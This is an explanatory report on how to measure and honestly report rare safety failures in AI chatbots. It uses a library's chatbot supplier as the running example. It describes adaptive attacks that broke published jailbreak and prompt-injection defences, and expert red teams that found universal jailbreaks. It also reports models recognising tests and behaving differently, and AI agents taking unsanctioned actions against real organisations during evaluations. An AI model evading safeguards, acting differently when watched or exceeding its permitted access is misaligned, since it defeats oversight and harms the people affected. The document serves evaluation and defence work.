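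Estimating a model's failure rate from its real responses takes a lot of compute when failures are rare. Angell and colleagues reduce this by making an unsafe version of the model, adjusting its internal activity while it writes so that harmful responses become common. They collect responses from this version and give each harmful one a weight, which is the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. Acceptable responses get a weight of zero. The average weight estimates the original model's failure rate. For example, if 250 of 500 responses are harmful and the original model is 5,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to write each of them, the estimate is 250/500 × 1/5,000, or 0.01%.

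This technique, called importance sampling, matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It requires access to the model's weights, and the estimate is only as accurate as the judge that decides which responses are harmful. Angell and colleagues also used estimates for 30% of their paraphrased requests to accurately predict the worst failure rates among the other 70%. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so most of the "unseen" requests were rewordings of ones they had already measured, which made the test easier than predicting failures on a new kind of request.

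Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict what share of harmful requests will succeed at least once in 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries for each. They assume that the success rates of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. If *A* is the share that succeeded within *n* tries, the forecast for *N* tries is

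1 − (1 − *A*) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

where *α* comes from fitting the curve. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and *α* is 0.4, the 40% that remain shrink to about 16% after 1,000 tries, so the forecast is 84%.

Over 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, this method was off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method that treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate. The simpler method repeated the supplier's mistake for individual requests, because it gave a rate of zero to every request with no hits in the first 100 tries and so predicted that those requests would never succeed.

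The method from Feng and colleagues still needs some requests to succeed during the test. If none do, the best-fitting curve and the forecast both put every success rate at zero. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) instead estimates how many responses a prompt is likely to need before the first unsafe one, with a guarantee that the estimate doesn't exceed the actual number for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. The paper also notes that a failure with a probability of one in a million will normally not appear in a test with ten responses per prompt.

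All the forecasts depend on future prompts being similar to the tested ones. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study attackers who adapt to the model. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. Fernhill's supplier can't use any of these methods, because its 300 clean responses contain too little information. It would have to send each prompt hundreds of times and hope for a few failures, or build the chatbot on an open model whose probabilities it can read directly.

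## Why flaws go unfound or unreported

A flaw in Fernhill's chatbot may go unreported because the tests missed it or because somebody found it and kept quiet. Researchers and developers documented many examples of both in 2025 and 2026.

### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

The largest set of negative results that did not hold up comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero after testing with fixed collections of known attacks or with general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

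Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against adaptive attackers that observe how a defence responds and change their approach until an attack succeeds. The attackers included three kinds of program and more than 500 participants in an online competition. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, add text to the prompt that reminds the model whose instructions to follow. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Of the four filters that screen text with a separate model, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

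Some defences rely on a secret, such as a check that the attacker doesn't know about. One of these, MELON, failed 76% of the time against a search that had no information about it, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked. Keeping its design secret therefore gave it only a little protection.

These failures are unlikely to be detector errors, because Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. But they gave the attackers a lot of computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. A defence that fails 95% of the time against such an attacker might still stop someone who gives up after ten minutes. The researchers say that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

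On a subset of the tests, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants in 100%. The comparison favours the humans, because a case counted as a success if any one of hundreds of people solved it, but it still shows that a defence can withstand an automated attack and fail against people.

### Defences that did better

Later studies are more encouraging, though most are small. *AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defence for AI agents and tests it with an attack program adapted from the one Nasr and colleagues used. Several older defences became much less effective under this attack. Against AttriGuard, the attack succeeded in 6.6% of cases with one model and 9.8% with another, and raising the attacker's limit from 200 queries to 500 did not increase the first figure. The test had only 61 cases, so 6.6% means four successes, with a Wilson interval of about 3% to 16%.

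In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), the defence stopped 94% of fixed attacks and 87% of adaptive ones, so adaptive attacks got through about twice as often (13% compared with 6%). The adaptive figure comes from 30 scenarios.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests Progent, a defence outside the model that restricts an agent's actions. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% of the time with it. A hand-made adaptive attack on Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Since an attacker who knows about Progent can always use the standard attack instead, the lower figure mostly shows that the adaptive attack was weak. In one of the three applications tested, no attacks succeeded even without Progent, so the results couldn't show whether the defence helped there.

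*AgentDyn* (2026) tried hand-made adaptive attacks on recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that they helped only slightly.

| Target | Fixed or standard attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching (Nasr and colleagues) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign (Nasr and colleagues) | 2% | 96% |
| The defence in *Composable Trust for Language Models* | 6% | 13% |
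| Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, in *AgentDyn* | 0% to 0.4% | 2.1% |

AgentDyn concludes that attacks currently lag behind defences. Another explanation is that a few attacks written by hand for a benchmark don't show what a determined attacker could do. The record of professional testers favours the second explanation, at least for jailbreaks.

### What experts found after the automated tests

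The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests models for AI companies and tries to break the models' safeguards. It looks mainly for universal jailbreaks. UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers had found one in every system they tested.

The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which released the model in July 2026, spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one GPU for about 80 years. With the best jailbreak it found, an attacker could complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that jailbreak's success rate fell to 0%.

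The 0% result was probably accurate, but it applied to only one attack. UK AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones they reported, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

The experts had some advantages over real attackers. They could read the exact policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they saw immediately whether a classifier had flagged their prompts. An outsider would probably need much longer. But safeguard designs can leak, so security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows them.

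FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, got a different result for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an automated toolkit that combined known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. The toolkit broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. It found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

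UK AISI reported jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol before launch, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks. These results can both be right, because OpenAI had already blocked the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, and FAR.AI's toolkit only recombined known techniques. FAR.AI also counted a jailbreak as universal only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, so a technique that worked on 70% of them would not have counted. FAR.AI warns that its result is "not a certificate of safety".

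GPT-5.5, an earlier model, had a similar history. UK AISI's universal jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Experts needed about six hours to develop it. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the fix worked. Until someone retests it, readers can't count the fix as a negative result.

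Expert red teams use automation too. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how UK AISI's red team, after a refusal, used its own algorithm to send thousands of prompts until the system complied. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Ordinary scans lack someone who studies the particular defence and adjusts the search to it.

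Safeguards have improved. UK AISI's experts needed ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. But both times are for requests about biological misuse, which companies guard against most heavily. The leader of UK AISI's red team says in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A system card that reports only the biology result would make that model look much more robust than it is.

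Testers can also miss whole groups of users. Majumdar and colleagues note that most red teaming is still limited to English. A clean scan in English is weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves in Polish or Urdu.

### Why public prompt sets wear out

Published jailbreak prompts have usually worked on at least one model. Developers can then train later models to refuse them, so a model may refuse every prompt in a published set without having become much better at refusing new ones.

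MetaSecAlign, a defence trained on a collection of attacks, still failed against 96% of adaptive ones. Circuit Breakers, which also relies on training, failed every time. Nasr and colleagues write that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

A fixed test can no longer show whether a new model is more robust than the last one once both get a perfect score. This happened with an OpenAI test that uses known prompt injections to target connectors, which link a model to outside services. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 out of 1, GPT-5.2 scored 0.971, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 1.000. On a second set with stronger attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910, so someone who saw only its first result might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had solved the problem.

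The system card doesn't establish how much of this improvement came from training on similar attacks and how much from a general gain in robustness. In August 2026, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, an attacking model that learns new strategies by playing against other models. Learning new strategies helps with the problem of fixed prompts, but GPT-Red will still miss some kinds of attack.

A public prompt set is still useful for finding bad models. If Fernhill's chatbot fails on jailbreaks that anyone can download, the supplier should fix the problem at once. A pass becomes weaker evidence each year, because more developers have had time to prepare for the same prompts.

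In *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (2010), Doupé, Cova and Vigna tested eleven website vulnerability scanners. They found that the scanners completely overlooked many classes of vulnerability, and that finding all of a site's pages was as hard as recognising a flaw on a page. A scanner that never got past a login form could therefore report no flaws in the pages behind it. Scanners for language models can miss flaws in the same way, because they may never reach long conversations or connected tools.

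### Models that recognise a test

A flaw can also stay hidden because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Developers look for this by counting how often a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, mentions that the model may be in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, reported that such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

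Newer measurements vary widely:

| Evaluator and test | Model | Share with signs of test recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5 | 43% |
| Apollo Research, same tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% |
| UK AISI, research tasks with an opportunity for sabotage | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.2% |
| UK AISI, tasks in which sabotage had already begun | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9% |

All four figures come from the GPT-5.6 system card. Apollo cautions that, despite the fall from 43% to 16%, GPT-5.6 Sol may recognise tests just as often and mention it less. OpenAI's own tests found slightly more "metagaming" in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, counting any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the answer. The two results aren't contradictory, because OpenAI used different tests and a broader definition, but they show that quoting a single rate of test recognition for a model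 would be misleading.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for models that deliberately performed badly. It found no reasoning about doing so, but in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. A model may also guess a test's purpose wrong. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completely misunderstood the purpose in about 70% of samples.

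When a model recognises test prompts, the effect on a scan depends on which ones it recognises. Suppose a chatbot normally fails in 1% of its responses, but recognises a random 16% of the test prompts and never fails on those. The scan would measure a failure rate of 0.84%, which is close enough for most purposes. But suppose it recognises every well-known jailbreak prompt and none of the ordinary questions. The scan would find no jailbreaks, and the result would not be evidence about jailbreaks the model doesn't recognise.

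Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI points out that a model may act carelessly because it believes it is in a toy environment where nothing has consequences.

Realistic tests help find flaws. OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, has the new model write the final reply, and checks those replies for failures. It found very little metagaming in this test, but most real conversations contain no attack, so the method is much better at estimating ordinary failures than at finding jailbreaks.

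### Flaws that someone found but did not report

Even a successful test doesn't help if the developer never learns the result. Longpre and Appel write that many researchers who find flaws don't report them, or report them to only one developer when they affect several.

Some researchers can't find anywhere to send a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google instead offers a thumbs-down button and a legal complaint form in its product, neither of which has a place to describe how a jailbreak works. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply.

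OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through their bounty programmes. Researchers must first apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars disclosure of "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without the company's consent, and OpenAI's covers all prompts and findings. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same flaw.

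There is good reason to delay disclosing a jailbreak until the developer has blocked it, because criminals could use it in the meantime. That doesn't justify keeping the existence of a repaired flaw secret forever. If a programme permanently bans disclosure and has no public findings, outsiders can't tell whether its participants found no flaws or many.

Legal risk can deter people from looking for flaws. Developers' terms often forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and a strict reading could cover ordinary red teaming. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that existing promises may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that offer this protection.

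A finding can go unacknowledged even after a researcher reports it. Developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often with unpublished criteria, and they like to announce that a model withstood outside testing. If a developer grades a submission just below its threshold for a serious jailbreak, it can truthfully say that nobody has submitted one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that developers ignore reports because they fear a written record would help someone sue them. They offer no direct evidence of this motive, and an overworked safety team would explain an unanswered email equally well.

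Both men have a stake in the subject. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper is describing his own unanswered report. It is easier to check what they say about the programmes' terms than about the companies' motives.

There has been some progress. After the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak, Anthropic opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish the finding at a time agreed with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. It has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a public scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks.

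### Incidents that stayed unknown for weeks

Companies can be slow to notice what their models did, even with access to all their own logs. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during its own cybersecurity evaluations. The first breach happened in April, at least three months before the disclosure, but the dates alone don't show how long Anthropic took to notice.

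The second case shows separate delays in discovery and reporting. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, so for at least six weeks it could have said honestly that it knew of no such incident. The Australian government did not know until OpenAI reported the incident in September.

An outsider would have seen the same thing on 1 July and on the day after OpenAI found out, namely no report. Only the company could have distinguished an undiscovered incident from an undisclosed one. (Some delay after discovery is reasonable, since a company has to confirm what happened before it can describe it.)

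Independent testers have the same problem. UK AISI has disclosed that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. A record of only the agents' task scores would not have shown this.

### Do bug bounties make silence informative?

A lack of reports can still be good evidence that a serious flaw is absent. If many skilled people search for a long time, can earn good money and are free to publish, somebody would probably have found the flaw and reported it.

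The reply is right in principle, but the formula for a clean test shows how much depends on disclosure. Suppose the library starts with a 50% probability that a flaw is absent, and a search has an 80% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If the finder always publishes, the lack of a report raises the probability that the flaw is absent to 83%. If the finder does the same search but publishes only one time in four, the chance of a public report when the flaw exists falls to 20%, and the lack of a report raises the probability of absence to only 56%.

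None of the AI programmes described above meets all the conditions. The bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks pay, but they are limited to selected participants and require confidentiality, and some have run for only a month or two. Anthropic's cyber programme is open and allows publication, but it doesn't pay. Strict terms may also drive away the most capable people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user who called a confidentiality agreement "a lot to ask", though a few forum comments don't establish how common that reaction is.

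In an earlier Anthropic bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype set of filters for Claude, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of them found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic put a revised version online and let anyone attack it. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, and one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

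The two searches covered different versions, because the prototype had refused too many harmless questions and Anthropic had relaxed it. The result of the first search, which took 3,000 hours, may therefore have been correct for the prototype. But anyone who had applied it to the revised version would have been wrong within days, even though the change was modest.

The curl project came closer to the ideal, with a paid bounty that ran for years and was open to anyone. Participants kept finding real vulnerabilities, and after the payments ended, reporters who used AI tools found still more in a codebase that the bounty had covered for years. Some of the code may have been new, but the result suggests that a long search mainly removes the flaws that its participants know how to find. An earlier failure to find flaws is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of their absence once a better tool is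 available.

Payment turned out to be a poor measure of effort, since curl received more and better reports after the bounty closed than in the year before. Judging what it means when a bounty turns up little requires knowing how many people tried, how long they spent, what tools they had and whether they were allowed to talk about what they found, none of which can be inferred from the size of the prize.

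## How to state a negative result

Suppose the supplier of Fernhill library's chatbot reports only, "Scanned on 3 March, no vulnerabilities found, safe to deploy." Like a bug bounty that turned up little, this doesn't tell a reader how hard anyone looked, although the supplier already has most of that information.

### What the statement has to include

A negative result, like a report of a flaw, should first give the exact target and when the test began and ended. It also has to list the safeguards that were active. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers for this list. It warns that a model tested only behind its safeguards can look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak. The library is buying a whole product, so the supplier should scan it with the filter on and state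 this in the report.

The supplier should list the attack types it tried and the ones it knows of but didn't try. Naming the scanner isn't enough, because scanners differ in what they can test. When Brokman and colleagues compared four scanners in 2024, only PyRIT could carry an attack over several turns, and garak and CyberSecEval supported only English. A clean garak scan from that time didn't test multi-turn attacks or other languages, no matter how many prompts it sent.

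Publishing the prompts could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass the test. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation ministry, suggests varying the level of detail by reader. Developers may need the full findings, trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive sensitive material under controls, and the public gets a general description.

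The total number of attempts means little on its own. As the earlier calculations showed, 300 clean attempts can support an upper bound of 1% or 26%, depending on how similar the prompts were. So the supplier has to report the number of templates, responses per prompt and unanswered requests, as well as any earlier scans of the same chatbot.

If people also attacked the chatbot, the library needs to know how many there were, how long they spent, and what experience and access they had. UK AISI's experts took about six hours to develop their universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. If they had stopped after two hours, they could have truthfully reported that they had found none. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risks. It also calls for evaluators to have access, where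 appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safeguards. A library's supplier needn't match that level of effort, but it should state what it did.

The statement should also give the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate, with the number of labelled responses used to measure each. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. For a clean scan, that sample has to include known failures, because a detector that never flags anything would agree perfectly with people on a set of only acceptable responses.

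The supplier can use these numbers to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The supplier should state the bound's confidence level and its assumptions about independence, the detector and future prompts. It should also say that the bound applies to the average failure rate over prompts of this kind, not to the rate a skilled attacker could achieve.

It also matters who ran the test and who paid for it. ISED wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, and McCaslin and colleagues recall how the tobacco industry selectively funded scientists who favoured it. A supplier that tests its own chatbot isn't necessarily biased and may have better access than an outsider, but the library should know that the supplier ran the test.

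Finally, the statement needs to include the conditions under which it expires. Developers who sign the EU code must tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case for releasing a model. They must update their report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model gains new tools, if a serious incident involves a similar model, or if evaluation methods materially improve. The last two can void a negative result even if the target hasn't changed. Nasr and colleagues tested existing defences with new attacks, which made most of the earlier near-zero success rates obsolete.

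### Positive controls

Besides describing the search, the supplier needs to show that it works by running the scan on a known flaw, which is called a positive control.

The easiest control is to run the same scanner, with the same settings, on a model known to be vulnerable, like an open model with weak refusals. This catches gross faults, such as a broken connection, a detector that never ran, or a target that returns empty text. But a model that complies with everything is easy to score, and detectors that work on one model's responses can fail on another's.

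Planting flaws in a copy of the real target is more informative because the copy writes in the same style. In this invented example, Fernhill's supplier makes five copies of the chatbot and gives each one a different flaw:

| Planted flaw | Found? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Insults the visitor in 2% of answers | Yes | The detector recognises the insults |
| Reveals its system prompt if the request is in an unusual text encoding | Yes | One probe uses that encoding |
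| Adds an insult at the end of long answers | No | The scanner cuts off each response at 150 tokens |
| Gives in when a visitor repeats a refused request twice | No | Every prompt starts a new conversation |
| Insults visitors who write in Polish | No | All the prompts are in English |

The scanner found two of the five planted flaws. The reasons it missed the other three are more useful than the figure "40% detected". Knowing them, the supplier can raise the token limit and repeat the test, and can list long conversations and Polish as untested. The percentage is a poor summary because it would rise if the supplier planted five more flaws that used text encodings, even though the scan would be no better.

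The planted flaw should be about as rare as the failures the supplier wants to rule out, because a frequent planted flaw can make a bad detector look good. A detector that catches only 10% of insults is almost certain to flag at least one in 600 responses if half of them contain insults, but has only a 45% chance if 1% do. Since a rare flaw may appear in some runs and not others, the supplier should repeat the control. If the scanner finds the flaw in 19 of 20 runs, the detection rate is 95%, with a Wilson interval of 76% to 99%.

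If the chatbot's filter blocks the planted insults, the scanner finds nothing because the filter worked. To test the detector, the supplier has to switch off the filter on the copy or insert the insults after the filter. It also helps if a colleague plants the flaws without telling the person who runs the scanner, who might otherwise choose probes to match them.

Software engineers have long planted bugs in programs to estimate how many real ones remain. If testers find 18 of 20 planted bugs and nine real ones, they have presumably found about 90% of the real ones too, so the program had about ten. The method assumes that real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones. It also fails when testers find no real bugs, because the estimate is then zero whether they found 18 planted bugs or two.

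A successful control proves that this scanner, on that day and with those settings, could find flaws like the planted ones. It doesn't prove that the scanner could find flaws nobody thought of planting, which are the ones an inventive attacker would look for. A control is still worth reporting, but neither McCaslin and colleagues' checklist nor ISED's list of minimum disclosures includes one.

### What VEX and card-payment scans got right

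Vendors of ordinary software have already had to solve parts of this problem. When researchers announce a vulnerability in a widely used component, thousands of companies have to tell their customers whether their products are affected. They can do so in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which names the product and the vulnerability and gives one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

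Under the minimum requirements that CISA published in 2023, a company that declares a product "not affected" by a vulnerability must add a standard justification or explain in its own words why the vulnerability has no impact. A scan that found nothing is not one of the five standard justifications, which are that the component isn't in the product, the vulnerable code isn't there, the product never runs that code, an attacker can't control it, or built-in protections already stop the attack.

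The VEX approach works well for flaws that depend on how a chatbot is built. If a published attack hides instructions in uploaded files and Fernhill's chatbot doesn't accept uploads, the supplier can say "not affected" and give the reason, which the library can check. The approach is a poor fit for the model's own behaviour, because nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and show that no wording will produce an insult, whereas a programmer can often show that a product never runs a certain function. A filter might count as a built-in protection, but filters sometimes fail, so the supplier would still have to give its measured failure rate. VEX also deals with one known vulnerability at a time, while "no vulnerabilities found" covers an open-ended list. The "under investigation" status would be useful to borrow, because it would let a supplier answer honestly before it has finished testing.

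The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires businesses within its scope to have an approved vendor scan their internet-facing systems at least once every three months. They must also scan after significant changes. Broadly, any vulnerability with a CVSS score of 4.0 or higher fails the scan. The business confirms that the scope is complete and acknowledges that a pass covers only the scanning requirement. If something blocks the scanner and nobody resolves the problem, the vendor must report a failure. A chatbot scan with 40% of its requests unanswered could not pass under a similar rule.

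To get and keep their approval, the vendors have to pass a positive control, in which they scan a test network that the industry's standards council has set up with known weaknesses. This would be the most valuable part to copy for AI scanners, though somebody would have to keep changing the planted flaws so that vendors couldn't tune their tools to them.

The pass mark carries over less well to chatbots. A card-payment scan looks mainly for known weaknesses and misconfigurations, and repeating it usually gives the same result. Chatbot failures are partly random, and CVSS gives a score of 0 to a health chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose. Card-payment rules also require penetration tests by people at least once a year, so even for card payments a clean scan isn't the only evidence.

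Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. A register can help a buyer identify an auditor, but the buyer would still need control results to judge whether the auditor's scanner can find vulnerabilities.

### What current guidance covers

Most official advice on reporting AI tests was written for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, announced a draft guide in January 2026 that covers only benchmarks. NIST expects to produce guidelines for other types of test later. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results from its advice, and McCaslin and colleagues also treat red teaming as a different method. Much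 of the advice in these three sources suits a scanner that sends fixed prompts, but none of them is a guide to reporting a scan that found nothing.

Three documents cover different parts of a negative statement:

| Element | McCaslin and colleagues | *Code of Practice for GPAI* | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Exact version and active safeguards | Versions, system prompt and safeguards | Version, settings and prompts |
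| Size and uncertainty | Number of items and runs, with uncertainty | All relevant results and how the developer got them | Description of the data, with confidence intervals |
| Detector | Whether anyone compared it with other graders | Scoring method and at least five random samples | How far people checked automatic scores |
| Testers | Time allowed for interpreting results before release | Access and other resources | Conflicts of interest |
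| Limits | Results that would prove the conclusion wrong | Conditions that would end the justification | Caveats and where results may not generalise |

The EU code is the most demanding of these for large developers. It requires them to test safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and to provide five random samples per evaluation. Those samples are a good check for broken runs, since a reader would notice five empty replies. They are much less useful for checking the detector, because if it misjudges one response in ten, five samples have only a 41% chance of including a mistake. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Buyers can't count on seeing any, because the full report goes to the AI Office and the public gets at most a summary.

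NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can conflate different notions of performance. Reports of clean scans can make the same mistake. If a chatbot passes 600 prompts, that result covers only those prompts. Saying "it fails on fewer than 1% of such prompts" is an estimate that extends to similar prompts the scan didn't test.

Developers disclose some of their search effort, but in different units that can't be converted into one another. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports GPU hours, FAR.AI reports prompts and dollars, UK AISI reports its experts' hours, and Anthropic reported people and hours for its bounty. A computer can run variations of a single idea for any number of hours, so a GPU total should come with the number of distinct strategies tried and what each one achieved.

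The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what developers disclose about dangerous capability tests with the EU code's requirements. Its entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and results that allow five attempts at a task. These details matter for a negative result because a model that fails on its first attempt may succeed by its fifth.

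### The supplier's line, rewritten

The supplier could rewrite "Scanned on 3 March, no vulnerabilities found, safe to deploy" as follows. In this invented example, the supplier has raised the scanner's token limit since its first control test.

> A scan of the chatbot on Fernhill Library's public website on 3 March 2026, from 09:10 to 11:40 UTC, found no confirmed insults or leaks of the system prompt in 600 scored responses. The chatbot used the February version of Larch 2 with system prompt 14 and the filter on, and the attached settings file lists everything else. The scanner sent 612 English prompts from 60 templates, each once in a new conversation, and twelve requests timed out. The attacks used role-play, text encodings and direct requests. One security engineer with two years' experience of testing chatbots and access to the system prompt also spent six hours trying to get an insult,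 and failed. The detector caught 45 of 50 known failures and wrongly flagged 2 of 200 acceptable responses. On 3 March it flagged seven responses, but two people read all seven and judged them acceptable. In a control test, the scanner found three of five planted flaws, missing one that needed several turns and one that needed Polish. With roughly 95% confidence, the average failure rate for prompts like these is below 0.6% if all the attempts were independent, or below 6% if prompts from the same template always fail together. Neither figure limits what a skilled attacker could achieve. The tests did not cover long automated conversations, other languages, or whether the chatbot gives correct opening hours. The supplier, which sells the chatbot, paid for these tests, and its own staff ran them. Scans on 17 and 24 February found leaks of the system prompt, and the supplier changed the prompt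 on 26 February. This result expires on 3 June 2026, or earlier if anyone changes the model, system prompt, filter or connected tools, or if a new attack succeeds against Larch 2.

The two bounds come from the rule of three, which gives 0.5% if all 600 attempts are independent and about 5%, ten times as much, if only the 60 templates are. The supplier divides both by 79%, the lower end of the interval for the detector's sensitivity, to allow for failures the detector missed.

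The seven false alarms make the record more believable, since a detector with a 1% false-positive rate should produce about six in 600 responses.

The revised statement omits "safe to deploy" because the library decides whether to deploy. It might accept a 6% bound on rude replies from a chatbot that only answers questions about books, but reject it if children are the main users. The library also still has to check the chatbot's answers about opening hours, where it is known to have failed.

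### Buyers who want a pass or fail

A library manager may reasonably object that nobody will read all this. Someone has to approve or refuse the purchase, and a one-word result is easier to put in a contract. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that test results increasingly inform credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to consider readers without technical training.

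Buyers can have a pass or fail, as card-payment scans show, if the report gives the criterion and expiry date for a pass. "Passed the library's March 2026 test for insults and prompt leaks, valid until 3 June or any change" is short enough for a contract. The buyer should set the pass mark before the test, because a supplier that sets it afterwards can choose one its product has already met.

The obvious pass mark, no failures at all, isn't always the best. Suppose the library wants to reject chatbots that fail in 1% of responses and accept those that fail in 0.1%. With 300 independent attempts and no failures allowed, the worse chatbot passes only 5% of the time, but the better one is rejected 26% of the time. With 1,000 attempts and up to four failures allowed, the worse chatbot passes about 3% of the time and the better one more than 99% of the time. The second test needs more attempts,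 but it makes both mistakes less often. (This suits rude replies. If a single failure could kill someone, the developer has to fix it whatever the pass mark.)

A fixed pass mark also gives suppliers a reason to train their chatbots on the test. ISED recommends keeping part of a test set private. The buyer or an independent tester could hold that part and replace it regularly. The full statement should stay attached to the certificate, because the next buyer may be a hospital that needs to know nobody tested the chatbot in Polish.
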